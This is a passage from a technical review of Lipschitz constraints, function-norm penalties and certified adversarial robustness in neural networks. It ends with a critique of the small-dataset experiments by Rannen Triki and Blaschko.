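The analogy with kernel methods also looks weaker than it did. Zhang and colleagues fitted MNIST exactly with a kernel method and no penalty, and got a test error of 1.2%. Transforming the images with wavelets first halved the error to 0.6%. The norm of the solution rose from about 220 to 390, but the two norms belong to different kernels, so comparing them means little. Adding a penalty helped neither version. Even without one, though, the norm influences the result, because the procedure picks the function with the smallest norm among all those that fit the data exactly.

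The experiments show that unregularised networks can generalise when they have 50,000 or more labelled images, but they don't show that penalties are useless. On ImageNet, weight decay alone raised accuracy from 59.8% to 67.2%, and all the regularisers together raised it to 77.8%. AlexNet with weight decay failed to fit the random labels, so a penalty can restrict what a network memorises. None of the runs penalised the function norm or the slope. They also didn't test small training sets, where Bietti and colleagues' logit-gradient penalty beat weight decay.

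### The absolute value under a norm-product bound

Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018), in *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples*, object to the practice of bounding the slope by the product of the layers' norms. Their example is $|x|$, which has a Lipschitz constant of 1. A ReLU network computes it with two hidden units:

$$|x|=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x).$$

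The weights into the hidden units are 1 and $-1$, and the weights out of them are 1 and 1. Each layer has spectral norm $\sqrt2$, so the product is 2. With the $\ell_\infty$ norm (the largest row sum of absolute weights), the layers have norms 1 and 2, so the product is again 2.

Huster and colleagues prove that no ReLU network for $|x|$ has a smaller product of $\ell_\infty$ norms, however many layers it has. They add up every change in the function's slope along a line, and then add the size of the slope at each end. For $|x|$ the slope changes by 2 and has size 1 at both ends, so this quantity, which they call the intrinsic variability, is 4. The proof follows it through the network:

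1. Along a line, each input coordinate has a constant slope of at most 1, so its variability is at most 2.
2. The weighted sums in a layer multiply the largest variability by at most the layer's $\ell_\infty$ norm.
3. ReLU never increases the variability. Where it flattens a dip below zero, the slope changes it creates at the edges are no larger than the ones it removes.

A network whose norms multiply to $k$ therefore has variability of at most $2k$, and $|x|$ needs $k\ge2$. Functions with more bends need a larger product. The two-unit network from the first section has variability 6, so no ReLU network can compute it with a product below 3, although its true Lipschitz constant is 2. Ten periods of a sine wave need a product of about 20, although the slope never exceeds 1.

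Their argument for extending the limit to spectral norms fails because it assumes that a matrix's spectral norm never exceeds its $\ell_\infty$ norm. A column of two ones has $\ell_\infty$ norm 1 and spectral norm $\sqrt2$. Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2018) give a valid result for spectral norms in *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation*. Suppose every layer has spectral norm at most 1, and every activation is monotonic, has slope at most 1 and acts on one unit at a time. If the network's gradient has length 1 almost everywhere, the network computes a linear function. Such networks therefore cannot compute $|x|$. The result also generalises the reason Gouk and colleagues couldn't fit a sine wave with their tightest constraint.

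The limits seem to matter in practice. Huster and colleagues trained a network with 500 hidden units on MNIST, penalising the norm product. A moderate penalty enlarged the region they could certify, but a stronger one lowered ordinary accuracy and eventually stopped improving the certificates. The same happened on the training images, which suggests underfitting.

### Sorting instead of ReLU

An activation that compares units with one another removes the obstacle. Anil and colleagues use GroupSort, which divides a layer's units into groups and sorts the values within each. With groups of two it is called MaxMin. To compute $|x|$, the first layer produces $x$ and $-x$, MaxMin sorts them into $|x|$ and $-|x|$, and the output layer keeps the first. Both layers have $\ell_\infty$ norm 1, so the product of their norms equals the true Lipschitz constant. Spectral norms of 1 also suffice if both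 layers use weights of $\pm1/\sqrt2$.

Sorting preserves the length of the gradient because it only rearranges values. Anil and colleagues prove that MaxMin networks with limits on their $\ell_\infty$ norms can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function on a bounded domain to any accuracy, but they leave the question open for spectral norms. *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* (2025) proves a similar result for a family of residual networks whose width is only three more than the number of inputs.

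Such theorems allow networks of any size, so they don't show how well a practical network will do. Anil and colleagues tested this with cone-shaped functions of slope 1. They limited the spectral norms and scored each network by the fraction of a known Wasserstein distance it recovered. With 128 inputs and three layers, ReLU networks scored 0.51, MaxMin networks 0.87, and networks that sorted the whole layer 1.00. With 512 inputs, MaxMin networks scored 0.72 with three layers and 0.88 with seven.

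### Logical OR and the $\ell_\infty$ setting

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness*, found a more serious limitation when attackers may change every pixel. If each of the $d$ inputs is 0 or 1, any two different input vectors are at $\ell_\infty$ distance 1, so a suitable 1-Lipschitz classifier can certify a radius of $\tfrac12$ for every example, whatever the labels. But for every non-constant labelling function that depends only on how many inputs are 1, there is a dataset on which no standard network can certify a radius above $1/(2d)$ for every example. Standard networks here have weight matrices with $\ell_\infty$ norm at most 1 and activations that act on single units.

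For logical OR, the dataset contains the all-zero input, labelled 0, and the $d$ inputs with a single 1, labelled 1.

1. The absolute weights into any first-layer unit add up to at most 1. Switching on one input chosen at random therefore changes the unit by at most $1/d$ on average.
2. Later layers take weighted sums under the same limit, and the activations don't enlarge changes. The average change stays at most $1/d$ at every depth, including in the two logits.
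3. The gap between the logits therefore changes by at most $2/d$ on average. To classify every example with margin $M$, it must change by at least $2M$ for every choice of input, so $M\le1/d$.
4. In the $\ell_\infty$ setting the certified radius is $M/2$, which is at most $1/(2d)$.

For an MNIST image, which has 784 pixels, that is about 0.0006, while experiments commonly use perturbations of 0.1 or 0.3. The result holds for any activation that acts on single units with slope at most 1, including $|x|$, so preserving the gradient's length isn't enough.

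MaxMin networks avoid this limit only if they are deep. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues prove that a MaxMin network needs more than $\log_2 d$ layers to approximate the maximum of $d$ inputs, so it needs at least 11 layers for 784 pixels. Earlier MaxMin networks had at most four layers because deeper ones are hard to train. In SortNet, which Zhang, Jiang and colleagues propose, each unit computes a weighted sum of all its sorted inputs, and training uses a random approximation that avoids the sorting. SortNet reached 93.4% certified accuracy on MNIST at radius 0.3, while the MaxMin network's certified accuracy was trivial.

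All these impossibility results concern networks with a norm limit on each layer. Gradient penalties and function norms don't constrain individual layers, so they don't exclude $|x|$ or OR.

### The parameters needed for a smooth fit

In *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, Bubeck and Sellke (2021) make three assumptions and prove a limit that relates the Lipschitz constant to the number of parameters $p$, training examples $n$ and input dimensions $d$. The limit applies to any architecture.

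- No parameter is larger than some polynomial in $n$ and $d$, and the function changes in a controlled way as the parameters change.
- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, or come from a mixture of distributions that do. This means that functions with a small slope are nearly constant on them: if $f$ has Lipschitz constant $L$, the probability that $f(x)$ differs from its mean by $t$ or more is at most $2e^{-dt^2/(2cL^2)}$, for a constant $c$. Uniform inputs on a sphere of radius 1 are an example.
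- The labels lie between $-1$ and 1 and are noisy. The noise level $\sigma^2$ is the average variance of the label once the input is known, and must be positive.

Then, with high probability, every function in the class satisfies

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(f(x_i)-y_i\big)^2\le\sigma^2-\epsilon\quad\Longrightarrow\quad\mathrm{Lip}(f)\ge\tilde\Omega\left(\frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}\right),$$

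where $\tilde\Omega$ hides constants and logarithms. In words, a function that fits the training data better than the noise level must be steep unless $p$ is around $nd$ or more.

The proof is simplest when each label is $1$ or $-1$ at random. To fit the data, a function with Lipschitz constant $L$, chosen before the data are drawn, must equal $1$ on about half the inputs and $-1$ on the others. Isoperimetry implies that at least one of these values has a probability of only about $e^{-d/L^2}$, so the chance that the function fits all $n$ examples is roughly $e^{-nd/L^2}$. With $N$ functions, the chance that any of them fits is at most $N$ times larger, and for $p$ parameters $\log N$ is roughly $p$. A fit is therefore unlikely unless $p$ is at least about $nd/L^2$.

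CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of 3,072 numbers each, so $nd$ is about 154 million. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues prove that a two-layer ReLU network with $2n+d$ weights, here about 103,000, can fit any labelling. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the law implies a Lipschitz constant of at least 39 for a network of that size, and at least about 10 for their Inception network, which has 1.65 million parameters.

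Penalising the slope of a network that is too small therefore prevents it from fitting the noise in the labels. If the aim is zero training error, the penalty conflicts with the loss, and a larger network is needed. But regularisation is often meant to avoid fitting noise. Bubeck and Sellke point out that the law's conclusion does not apply if training stops at the noise level. The law also does not cover noiseless labels or bound the error on new data.

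The law constrains networks least when labelled data are scarce. For the 600 labelled digits in Rannen Triki and Blaschko's experiment, $nd$ is about 470,000, and a modest network has more parameters than that. The law also doesn't apply to averages over inputs. Bubeck and Sellke note that a function can fit the data exactly while its mean squared gradient over the input distribution is exponentially small. The law therefore doesn't prevent a gradient penalty from reaching a low value.

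How far the law describes real images is uncertain. In a discussion they call highly speculative, Bubeck and Sellke suggest replacing $d$ with a smaller effective dimension, and estimate that robust ImageNet models need $10^{10}$ to $10^{11}$ parameters, compared with at most $10^9$ in the robustly trained networks of the time. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops the isoperimetry assumption and finds that, for general distributions, a number of parameters proportional to $n$ may be enough.

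### Separated classes and the accuracy trade-off

Tsipras and colleagues used a distribution with many fragile features, like the one in the first section, to argue that the conflict between accuracy and robustness may be inherent. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, checked whether real image data allow both. They measured the $\ell_\infty$ distance from each image to the nearest training image of another class.

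| Dataset | Smallest distance, test images | Smallest distance, training images | Usual attack size |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |

The SVHN training figure leaves out three of 73,257 images, which were either duplicates with conflicting labels or very noisy. Restricted ImageNet, a subset of the ImageNet classes, had a few similar cases. On all four datasets, half the smallest distance is larger than the usual attack size.

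If any two classes are at least $2r$ apart, an accurate classifier that is robust up to radius $r$ must exist. Yang and colleagues construct one by giving each class $i$ the score

$$f_i(x)=\frac{1}{r}\,\mathrm{dist}(x,\text{class }i)$$

and choosing the class with the lowest score. An input from class $y$ has score 0 for its own class and at least 2 for the others. Moving it by less than $r$ changes each score by less than 1, so the order can't change. The Lipschitz constant of each score is at most $1/r$. The distribution in Tsipras and colleagues' example escapes this argument because its classes overlap, and its lower bound needs perturbations of at least the full distance between the class means.

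The construction doesn't show how to find such a classifier, because it requires the distance to every possible image of each class. Replacing all possible images with the training images gives the nearest-neighbour classifier. Yang and colleagues' measurements show that test images are far from training images of other classes, but not that they are closer to images of their own class. Pixel distance is a poor guide to the class of a photograph. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues' kernel method on raw CIFAR-10 pixels got 46% of test images wrong.

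The existence argument also works for random labels, as long as images with different labels aren't too close together. For points spread over a high-dimensional sphere, Bubeck and Sellke construct a function with a smooth bump at each training input, and its slope is bounded whatever the labels are. A classifier can therefore memorise its training data and still have a small Lipschitz constant, so smoothness alone doesn't explain why it would be right on new images.

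Yang and colleagues' training experiments show the same problem. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training reduced their estimate of the average local Lipschitz constant at test images from 426 to 26. Accuracy under PGD attack was about 93% on training images but 44% on test images, and ordinary test accuracy fell from 93.8% to 83.5%. TRADES, a variant of adversarial training with an adjustable weight on local smoothness, gave similar gaps. On Restricted ImageNet, raising that weight from 3 to 6 halved the local Lipschitz constant, but accuracy under attack stayed at about 82% and ordinary accuracy fell by almost 2 points.

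They argue that the trade-off comes from current training methods, and that ordinary tools against overfitting can reduce it. On CIFAR-10, adding dropout to the smoother version of TRADES raised accuracy under attack from 48.6% to 52.3%. With plain adversarial training, however, dropout slightly lowered accuracy under attack and raised the local Lipschitz constant, although the paper claims that dropout lowers the constant for all methods.

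*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024), which studies 1-Lipschitz classifiers, also identifies generalisation as the main difficulty in learning robust classifiers, and stresses the amount of training data. Huster and colleagues had instead blamed underfitting. The two explanations are compatible, because the ReLU networks Huster and colleagues studied had a norm-product penalty that excludes many smooth functions, while adversarial training leaves a network free enough to memorise how to resist attacks on its training images.

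## Does a small function norm make a network less sensitive to its input?

Spectral limits and gradient penalties act directly on a network's slope. The function-norm penalty has no slope term, so it can affect sensitivity only indirectly, through the size of the outputs. Whether it does is largely a mathematical question, and the steps below without a cited source are direct calculations, not results from the literature.

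### Small functions can be steep

Compare two functions on the interval from 0 to 1:

$$f(x)=0.1\sin(1000x),\qquad g(x)=10.$$

The sine wave has a weighted L2 norm of about 0.07 under a uniform $Q$, and its steepest slope is 100. The constant function has a norm of 10 and a slope of 0. If each function is the gap between two logits, the sine classifier changes its predicted class every 0.003 units of input, and the constant one never does. The function with the smaller norm is therefore the more sensitive one. ReLU networks can also combine a small norm with a steep slope. A triangle wave with height 0.1 and slope 100 needs about 500 hidden units on this interval, and its norm is even smaller, at 0.06.

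Rannen Triki and Blaschko expected slice sampling to produce a less complex function because it concentrates the penalty where the outputs are high. This reasoning uses high outputs as a measure of complexity, but in this pair the function with higher outputs is the simpler one.

The counterexample shows that a small norm does not bound a function's slope, but it doesn't show that training would find the sine wave. When labels are scarce, though, the penalty can favour steeper functions, such as the spikes described earlier, which pass through every training point with a norm close to zero. A network's architecture and training procedure may still keep it from learning such functions.

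### Shrinking every logit

The most obvious way to reduce the function norm is to shrink all the logits together. Multiplying them by 0.1 divides the norm, the Lipschitz constant and every margin by ten. For any network and input, this leaves the decision and the certified radius unchanged, as it did for the two-unit network in the first section. Anyone can rescale a finished network this way without further training, so a tenfold drop in the Lipschitz constant is no evidence of robustness if the margins have also fallen tenfold.

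Cross-entropy opposes this shrinking because it rises when margins fall. The point where the two balance can be found exactly if data are unlimited, the network is unrestricted and $Q$ equals the data distribution. The loss and the penalty are then averages over the same inputs, and neither has a term linking one input to another, so the best output at each input depends only on the label probabilities there.

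For two classes with logits $M/2$ and $-M/2$, where now $M$ may be negative, let $p(x)$ be the probability of the first class and $\sigma(M)=1/(1+e^{-M})$. Minimising the penalised loss at each input gives

$$\sigma(M)+\lambda M=p(x).$$

The solution is zero exactly where $p(x)=\tfrac12$, so the decision boundary is the same for every $\lambda$. Differentiating gives the slope:

$$M'(x)=\frac{p'(x)}{\sigma'(M)+\lambda}.$$

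In this setting, the penalty limits the network's slope to at most $1/\lambda$ times the slope of the label probability. The effect is strongest where the network would be most confident, because without the penalty the denominator approaches zero as the label becomes certain, and the slope can become very large.

That limit need not improve the guarantee. For example, with one input and $p(x)=\sigma(x)$, the margin without the penalty is $M=x$. Its slope is 1, so the guaranteed radius at $x=3$ is 3, the exact distance to the boundary. With $\lambda=0.1$, the steepest slope falls to 0.71, but the margin at $x=3$ falls proportionally more, to 1.44. The guaranteed radius therefore shrinks to 2.0, although the boundary hasn't moved.

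### Curvature

A limit on size implies a limit on slope if the function can't bend too sharply. Let $f$ be a function on the whole real line with $|f|\le A$ and $|f''|\le B$. Comparing its values at $x+h$ and $x-h$ by Taylor expansion gives

$$|f'(x)|\le\frac Ah+\frac{Bh}2.$$

This holds for every positive $h$, and the best choice is $h=\sqrt{2A/B}$. The result is a classical inequality associated with Edmund Landau:

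$$\sup|f'|^2\le2\,\sup|f|\,\sup|f''|.$$

Intuitively, if a function is steep somewhere and its slope can only change slowly, its value must change a lot before it levels off. For the sine wave, $A=0.1$ and $B=100{,}000$, so the inequality allows a slope of up to 141, and the actual maximum is 100. The bound is this large because the curvature is very large.

A ReLU network has no finite $B$. Its slope jumps at each kink, so it can represent a triangle wave whose height stays at 0.1 while its slope grows without limit. Smooth activations such as GELU make $B$ finite, but its value depends on the weights, and the function-norm penalty does not prevent it from growing. For example, multiplying the weights into a GELU unit by 100 and dividing the outgoing weights by 100 makes the corner a hundred times sharper. With a large enough factor, the unit behaves almost exactly like a ReLU.

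The inequality also requires a limit on the largest output, while the penalty measures an average. As the earlier calculation for functions of limited slope showed, lowering the average in thousands of dimensions hardly lowers the largest possible output. Limiting the curvature instead of the slope gives almost the same result.

### Adding noise to the samples

Adding noise to the samples seems a more promising way to bring slope into the penalty. Suppose that each sampled input $x$ becomes $x+s\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is standard Gaussian noise and $s$ is small. For a smooth function with one output, a second-order expansion of the squared output gives

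$$\mathbb{E}_\varepsilon\big[f(x+s\varepsilon)^2\big]\approx f(x)^2+s^2\Big(\|\nabla f(x)\|_2^2+f(x)\,\Delta f(x)\Big),$$

where $\Delta f$ is the sum of the second derivatives with respect to each input coordinate. The first term in the bracket is a gradient penalty. The second is a curvature term, which can be negative.

*Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization* (Bishop, 1995) analyses the corresponding expansion for labelled inputs and squared error. The curvature term now contains $f(x)-t$, where $t$ is the target, in place of $f(x)$. (The published formula has an extra factor of $\tfrac12$ on this term, which doesn't affect the conclusion.) At the minimum of the loss, the output is close to the average target at each input, so the curvature term nearly vanishes. To this order, training with a little noise is therefore equivalent to penalising the gradient of the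 output with respect to the input.

Apart from a constant factor, the function-norm penalty is Bishop's squared error with every target set to zero. But the classification loss keeps a trained classifier's outputs away from zero, so Bishop's reason for dropping the curvature term doesn't apply here.

Minimising the remaining term can make the network less smooth. In the two-unit network, the output peaks at 2 where $x=1$. The penalty at that input is 4 without noise and 3.55 with $s=0.1$, because noise in either direction lowers the output. Making the sides of the peak steeper would, up to a point, reduce the penalty further.

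Averaging over $Q$ makes the problem clearer. Let $q$ be the density of $Q$, smooth and vanishing at the edges of the input space. Integrating by parts twice turns the average of the whole bracket into

$$\frac12\int f(x)^2\,\Delta q(x)\,dx.$$

Wherever the density is roughly constant, the gradient and curvature terms cancel on average, so the slope disappears from the penalty. Adding noise to the samples only blurs $Q$, so the penalty is still a function norm under the blurred distribution. The sine wave still has a norm of at most 0.1 under any such distribution.

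The gradient term matters more when the samples are few and far apart compared with the noise. If a ReLU network has no kink within range of the noise around $x$, its curvature there is zero and the penalty at that sample is exactly $f(x)^2+s^2\|\nabla f(x)\|_2^2$. Even then, the gradient term may add little to the penalty. With an output of 5, a gradient of length 1 and $s=0.1$, the output term is 25 and the gradient term is 0.01. A large network could also easily have kinks within range of the noise, since noise of 0.1 per coordinate on a CIFAR-10 image has a total length of about 5.5.

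In their 2016 experiments, Rannen Triki and Blaschko drew the penalty's inputs from the data or by slice sampling, without adding Gaussian noise, so this gradient term can't have contributed to their results.

### Averaging the network's output over noise

A small norm does limit the slope of a related function, the network's average output over noisy copies of an input:

$$f_s(x)=\mathbb{E}_\varepsilon\big[f(x+s\varepsilon)\big].$$

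This function is smooth even if $f$ has kinks. Differentiating the Gaussian density instead of $f$ gives

$$\nabla f_s(x)=\frac1s\,\mathbb{E}_\varepsilon\big[\varepsilon\,f(x+s\varepsilon)\big].$$

For any direction $u$ of length 1, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

$$u\cdot\nabla f_s(x)\le\frac1s\Big(\mathbb{E}_\varepsilon\big[(u\cdot\varepsilon)^2\big]\Big)^{1/2}\Big(\mathbb{E}_\varepsilon\big[f(x+s\varepsilon)^2\big]\Big)^{1/2}.$$

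The first expectation is 1, so the slope of $f_s$ at $x$ is at most the function norm divided by $s$, with the norm taken over noisy copies of $x$. The same argument works for a vector of logits. It doesn't depend on the architecture or the number of input dimensions.

For the sine wave with $s=0.01$, the bound is about 7, while the network's own slope reaches 100. The averaged function is almost perfectly flat because the noise spans several periods of the wave. For the two-unit network at $x=1$ with $s=0.1$, the bound is 18.8 and the true slope of the average is 0.5. Most of the gap comes from the constant part of the output. Since the noise has mean zero, one can subtract the mean output first, which replaces the norm with the standard deviation and lowers the bound to 1.03.

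The norm in this bound is local to each input. Averaging the squared bound over $Q$ shows that the root-mean-square slope of $f_s$ is at most the norm under the blurred distribution divided by $s$. Penalising the function norm on noisy samples therefore limits the average slope of $f_s$, but not its slope at the worst input or the slope of the network itself.

Someone who wants the benefit has to deploy $f_s$, which means running the network many times on each input. Even then a smaller norm isn't enough. If $N$ is the largest local norm at any input and $M_s$ is the margin of the averaged logits, the certified radius is at least

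$$\frac{s\,M_s}{\sqrt2\,N}.$$

Shrinking the logits reduces $M_s$ and $N$ by the same factor, so it leaves this radius unchanged too. The radius never exceeds $s$, because the averaged margin can't be larger than $\sqrt2\,N$. To increase the radius, training would have to lower the norm while preserving the margin.

### Does controlling the L2 norm control the RKHS norm?

The June 2018 revision claims that controlling the weighted L2 norm also controls the RKHS norm. If this were true, a small L2 norm would limit the network's Lipschitz constant, which is at most the RKHS norm in Bietti and colleagues' construction. The revision cites two works on kernel methods for this claim, but the cited results give the opposite inequality, in which the RKHS norm bounds the L2 norm.

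Its derivation is short. Recall that a kernel method represents a function's value as $f(x)=\langle f,\Phi(x)\rangle_{\mathcal H}$, and write $k(x,x)=\|\Phi(x)\|_{\mathcal H}^2$. By Cauchy–Schwarz, $|f(x)|\le\|f\|_{\mathcal H}\sqrt{k(x,x)}$. Squaring and averaging over $Q$ gives

$$\|f\|_{2,Q}\le\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}\,k(x,x)\Big)^{1/2}\|f\|_{\mathcal H}.$$

A small RKHS norm therefore implies a small L2 norm. *Sobolev norm inconsistency of kernel interpolation* (2025) gives the same constant, as a measure of the inclusion of the RKHS in the space of functions with finite L2 norm. The claim rests partly on a 2008 book by Steinwart and Christmann. *Finite-Particle Rates for Regularized Stein Variational Gradient Descent* (2026) restates the book's result that this inclusion is continuous, which means that the L2 norm is at most a constant times the RKHS norm.

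In the other work, *Regularization in kernel learning*, Mendelson and Neeman (2010) again bound a function's size by its RKHS norm, noting in the introduction that, for a bounded kernel, the function's largest value is at most a constant times that norm. They use the L2 norm in their analysis to show that relatively few functions of a given RKHS norm also have a substantial L2 size in many directions. They conclude that a kernel method can use a penalty that grows more slowly than the square of the RKHS norm. The penalty still increases with the RKHS norm, which they don't replace with the L2 norm.

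To see how far the reverse inequality fails, one can break a function into standard components, much as one breaks a sound into frequencies. *Minimax Linear Estimation of the Retargeted Mean* (2019) describes a set of functions $\phi_1,\phi_2,\dots$ that are perpendicular to one another and have L2 norm 1. The same functions multiplied by $\sqrt{\lambda_j}$ have RKHS norm 1, where the positive numbers $\lambda_j$ are the kernel's eigenvalues. For $f=\sum_jc_j\phi_j$ this gives

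$$\|f\|_{2,Q}^2=\sum_jc_j^2,\qquad\|f\|_{\mathcal H}^2=\sum_j\frac{c_j^2}{\lambda_j}.$$

The eigenvalues sum to the average of $k(x,x)$, so if there are infinitely many, they must approach zero. The L2 norm weights all components equally, while the RKHS norm penalises components with smaller eigenvalues more heavily.

Mendelson and Neeman mention an example in which the components are ordinary sine and cosine waves, the periodic Gaussian kernel on the interval from 0 to 1. With a kernel width of 0.1, the wave $\sqrt2\sin(2\pi jx)$ has the following norms:

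| Frequency $j$ | L2 norm | RKHS norm | Steepest slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.2 | 8.9 |
| 5 | 1 | 23.6 | 44 |
| 10 | 1 | 38,600 | 89 |

No constant multiple of the L2 column bounds the RKHS column from above at every frequency. This also holds for other kernels. *Equivalence of modes of convergence on reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2014) proves that, under mild conditions, the inclusion of the RKHS in L2 is compact, meaning that any sequence of functions with bounded RKHS norm has a subsequence that converges in the L2 norm. If a constant multiple of the L2 norm bounded the RKHS norm, that subsequence would also converge in the RKHS norm. But an infinite sequence of orthogonal functions with RKHS norm 1 has no subsequence that converges in that norm, so no such constant exists for any infinite-dimensional RKHS that meets the paper's conditions.

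### The test on photographs of flowers

Rannen Triki and colleagues tested the revision's claim on the Oxford Flowers dataset, which has 80 photographs of each of 17 kinds of flower. The first version, from October 2017, contains the same experiment but presents it as a check on the stability bounds. They trained kernelised logistic regression on 10% of the images, or 136, and tested it on 20%. They drew unlabelled inputs for the L2 penalty from the remaining 70%, trying four amounts that ranged from 20% to 70% of the dataset. They chose the strength of each penalty by cross-validation and repeated the procedure on ten different splits of the data.

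The L2 and RKHS penalties gave similar test accuracy, which Rannen Triki and colleagues took as a sign that the two norms have an equivalent effect. But similar accuracy doesn't show that the functions trained with the L2 penalty had small RKHS norms. The RKHS norm is easy to compute for a kernel method, so they could have tested the claim directly.

The set-up also avoids the case in which the claim fails. Kernel methods normally rely on a theorem that the best function is a combination of kernel functions centred on the training inputs. The theorem requires a penalty that increases with the RKHS norm. Rannen Triki and colleagues acknowledge in the first version that the L2 penalty doesn't meet this requirement, so they explicitly restrict the functions to such combinations. With 136 training images, the function space has at most 136 dimensions per class.

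In a finite-dimensional space, any two norms are within constant factors of each other, so a reverse inequality exists, but its constant can be very large. For combinations of waves with frequencies up to 10, it is 38,600 with the kernel in the table, and each extra component can make it larger. The result doesn't apply to networks, because their functions don't form a fixed finite-dimensional space. The kernel functions in the flower experiment were also averages of Gaussian kernels, so both penalties were applied to functions that were already fairly smooth.

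### Adding slope to the penalty

The revision also compares the L2 penalty with a Sobolev norm, which measures a function together with its derivatives. The simplest version adds the average squared slope to the average squared size:

$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim Q}\Big[\|f(z)\|_2^2+\|J(z)\|_F^2\Big],$$

where $J$ is the Jacobian of the logits. In ten trials with 300 labelled MNIST digits, adding a slope term gave about the same performance as the plain L2 penalty.

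Test accuracy depends only on whether each margin is positive, so the two penalties could have produced networks with very different slopes and the same accuracy. Hoffman and colleagues reduced the Jacobian norm thirtyfold on the same dataset, and accuracy rose by only 0.1 points. The result therefore doesn't support the conclusion that the L2 penalty already controls slope and makes an explicit slope term redundant. The slope term may also have been too weak relative to the size term to change the network much, or ten trials may have been too few to detect a small difference.

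Even classifiers with equal slopes can differ in robustness. Suppose the test inputs are 0 and 1, from different classes, and two classifiers use the gaps $x-0.5$ and $x-0.01$. Both classify the two inputs correctly and have slope 1. The first withstands any perturbation smaller than 0.5 at either input, but a perturbation of just over 0.01 changes the second classifier's answer at 0. *Function Norms for Neural Networks* demonstrates the L2 penalty on an image segmentation task, but good performance on that task would not show whether the penalty makes a network less sensitive to its input. An experiment on sensitivity would need to compare margins relative to local slope on the same test images, or accuracy when those images are perturbed.

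## Did the function-norm penalty cause the gains on small datasets?

The function-norm penalty's most impressive result is in the 2016 paper, where Rannen Triki and Blaschko trained networks on 100 labelled MNIST digits. The network with the penalty classified 80.53% of the test images correctly, compared with 30.27% for the network with weight decay. The 50-point difference is too large to be chance, but other details in the paper suggest that most of it came from how they trained the two networks rather than from the penalty.

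### The 2016 results

The penalty's advantage on MNIST disappears when labels are plentiful. With 12,000 labels, accuracy was 97.99% with the penalty and 98.26% with weight decay. The table gives test accuracy on CIFAR-10 in per cent, with the penalty's inputs drawn either from the unlabelled images or by slice sampling.

| Labelled images | Weight decay | Weight decay, 10% dropout | Weight decay, 50% dropout | Function norm, data samples | Function norm, slice sampling |
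|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 71.53 | 69.35 | 40.79 | 71.90 | 72.02 |
| 5,000 | 67.27 | 64.59 | 28.08 | 68.26 | 68.21 |
| 1,000 | 52.57 | 47.99 | 12.03 | 50.75 | 54.38 |
| 500 | 43.64 | 37.16 | 11.57 | 39.96 | 48.47 |

Rannen Triki and Blaschko's method beat weight decay and dropout in every row when it used slice sampling. When it sampled from the data instead, it scored 1.8 points below weight decay with 1,000 labels and 3.7 points below with 500, even though it is meant for small training sets. They nevertheless write that their method always did better than the alternatives. They also describe the 72% accuracy with 10,000 labels as close to the network's best with all 50,000, which was 80.4%.

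With 1,000 labels, the network trained with 50% dropout reached only 12% accuracy, barely above chance. Dropout slows training but doesn't normally stop a network from learning, so the dropout runs may have ended long before the networks converged.

### Weakening the penalty a millionfold

In an appendix to the paper, Rannen Triki and Blaschko in effect tested whether the penalty matters. They trained networks on 600 labelled digits with eight values of $\lambda$, each a tenth of the one before, and measured accuracy on 8,000 test images.

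| $\lambda$ | 50 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.0005 | 0.00005 | 0.000005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 10.34 | 93.24 | 92.76 | 92.45 | 93.00 | 92.72 | 92.74 | 92.65 |

A penalty weight of 50 overwhelms the loss, and the network learns nothing. For penalty weights from 5 down to 0.000005, accuracy stays between 92.45% and 93.24% with no clear trend. Testing on 8,000 images gives a standard error of about 0.3 points, so the seven accuracies are hard to tell apart. Weight decay alone gave about 88%.

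The penalty's effect on the outputs should vary greatly over this range. In the earlier two-class example, lowering $\lambda$ from 5 to 0.000005 raises the best margin from about 0.095 to about 9.9, and the probability of the correct class from 52% to 99.995%. If smaller outputs caused the extra accuracy, the advantage over weight decay should have shrunk as the penalty weakened.

The function-norm penalty did not cause the gains, so the likely cause is something all seven successful runs shared. The obvious control would have been to run the same algorithm with $\lambda = 0$, but zero was not one of the eight values tested.

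### An undertrained baseline

The 30.27% accuracy for weight decay is also far below what other researchers have obtained. *Semi-supervised Learning with Deep Generative Models* (Kingma et al., 2014) reports test errors of 25.8% for a fully connected network and 23.0% for a convolutional one (77.0% accuracy) after ordinary supervised training on 100 MNIST digits. Compared with that convolutional network, the penalty's advantage at 100 labels falls from 50 points to 3.5. With 600 labels, the convolutional network reached 92.3% accuracy, about the same as the penalised networks in the sweep.

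Two experiments described in the section on gradient penalties did better with 300 digits than the 2016 baseline did with twice as many. Bietti and colleagues got 89.3% with weight decay, and Hoffman and colleagues got 90.4% without any regulariser.

The penalised network may have done better because it received more weight updates. Algorithm 1 in the 2016 paper fills each batch with labelled and unlabelled images in proportion to the sizes of the two pools, so one pass through the data takes many more updates with the penalty than without it. With 600 labelled digits and batches of 100, a pass takes 6 updates for weight decay and 600 for the penalised network. If both networks trained for the same number of passes, the penalised one received 100 times as many updates. It would have received these extra updates however weak the penalty was, which fits the flat results in the sweep.

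The next table compares this ratio with the advantage of the function norm (with data samples) over weight decay, assuming that all the remaining training images served as unlabelled data.

| Dataset | Labelled images | Updates per pass, relative to weight decay | Advantage in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 12,000 | 5 | −0.3 |
| MNIST | 600 | 100 | about 5 |
| MNIST | 100 | 600 | 50.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | 5 | 0.4 |
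| CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | 10 | 1.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | −1.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 500 | 100 | −3.7 |

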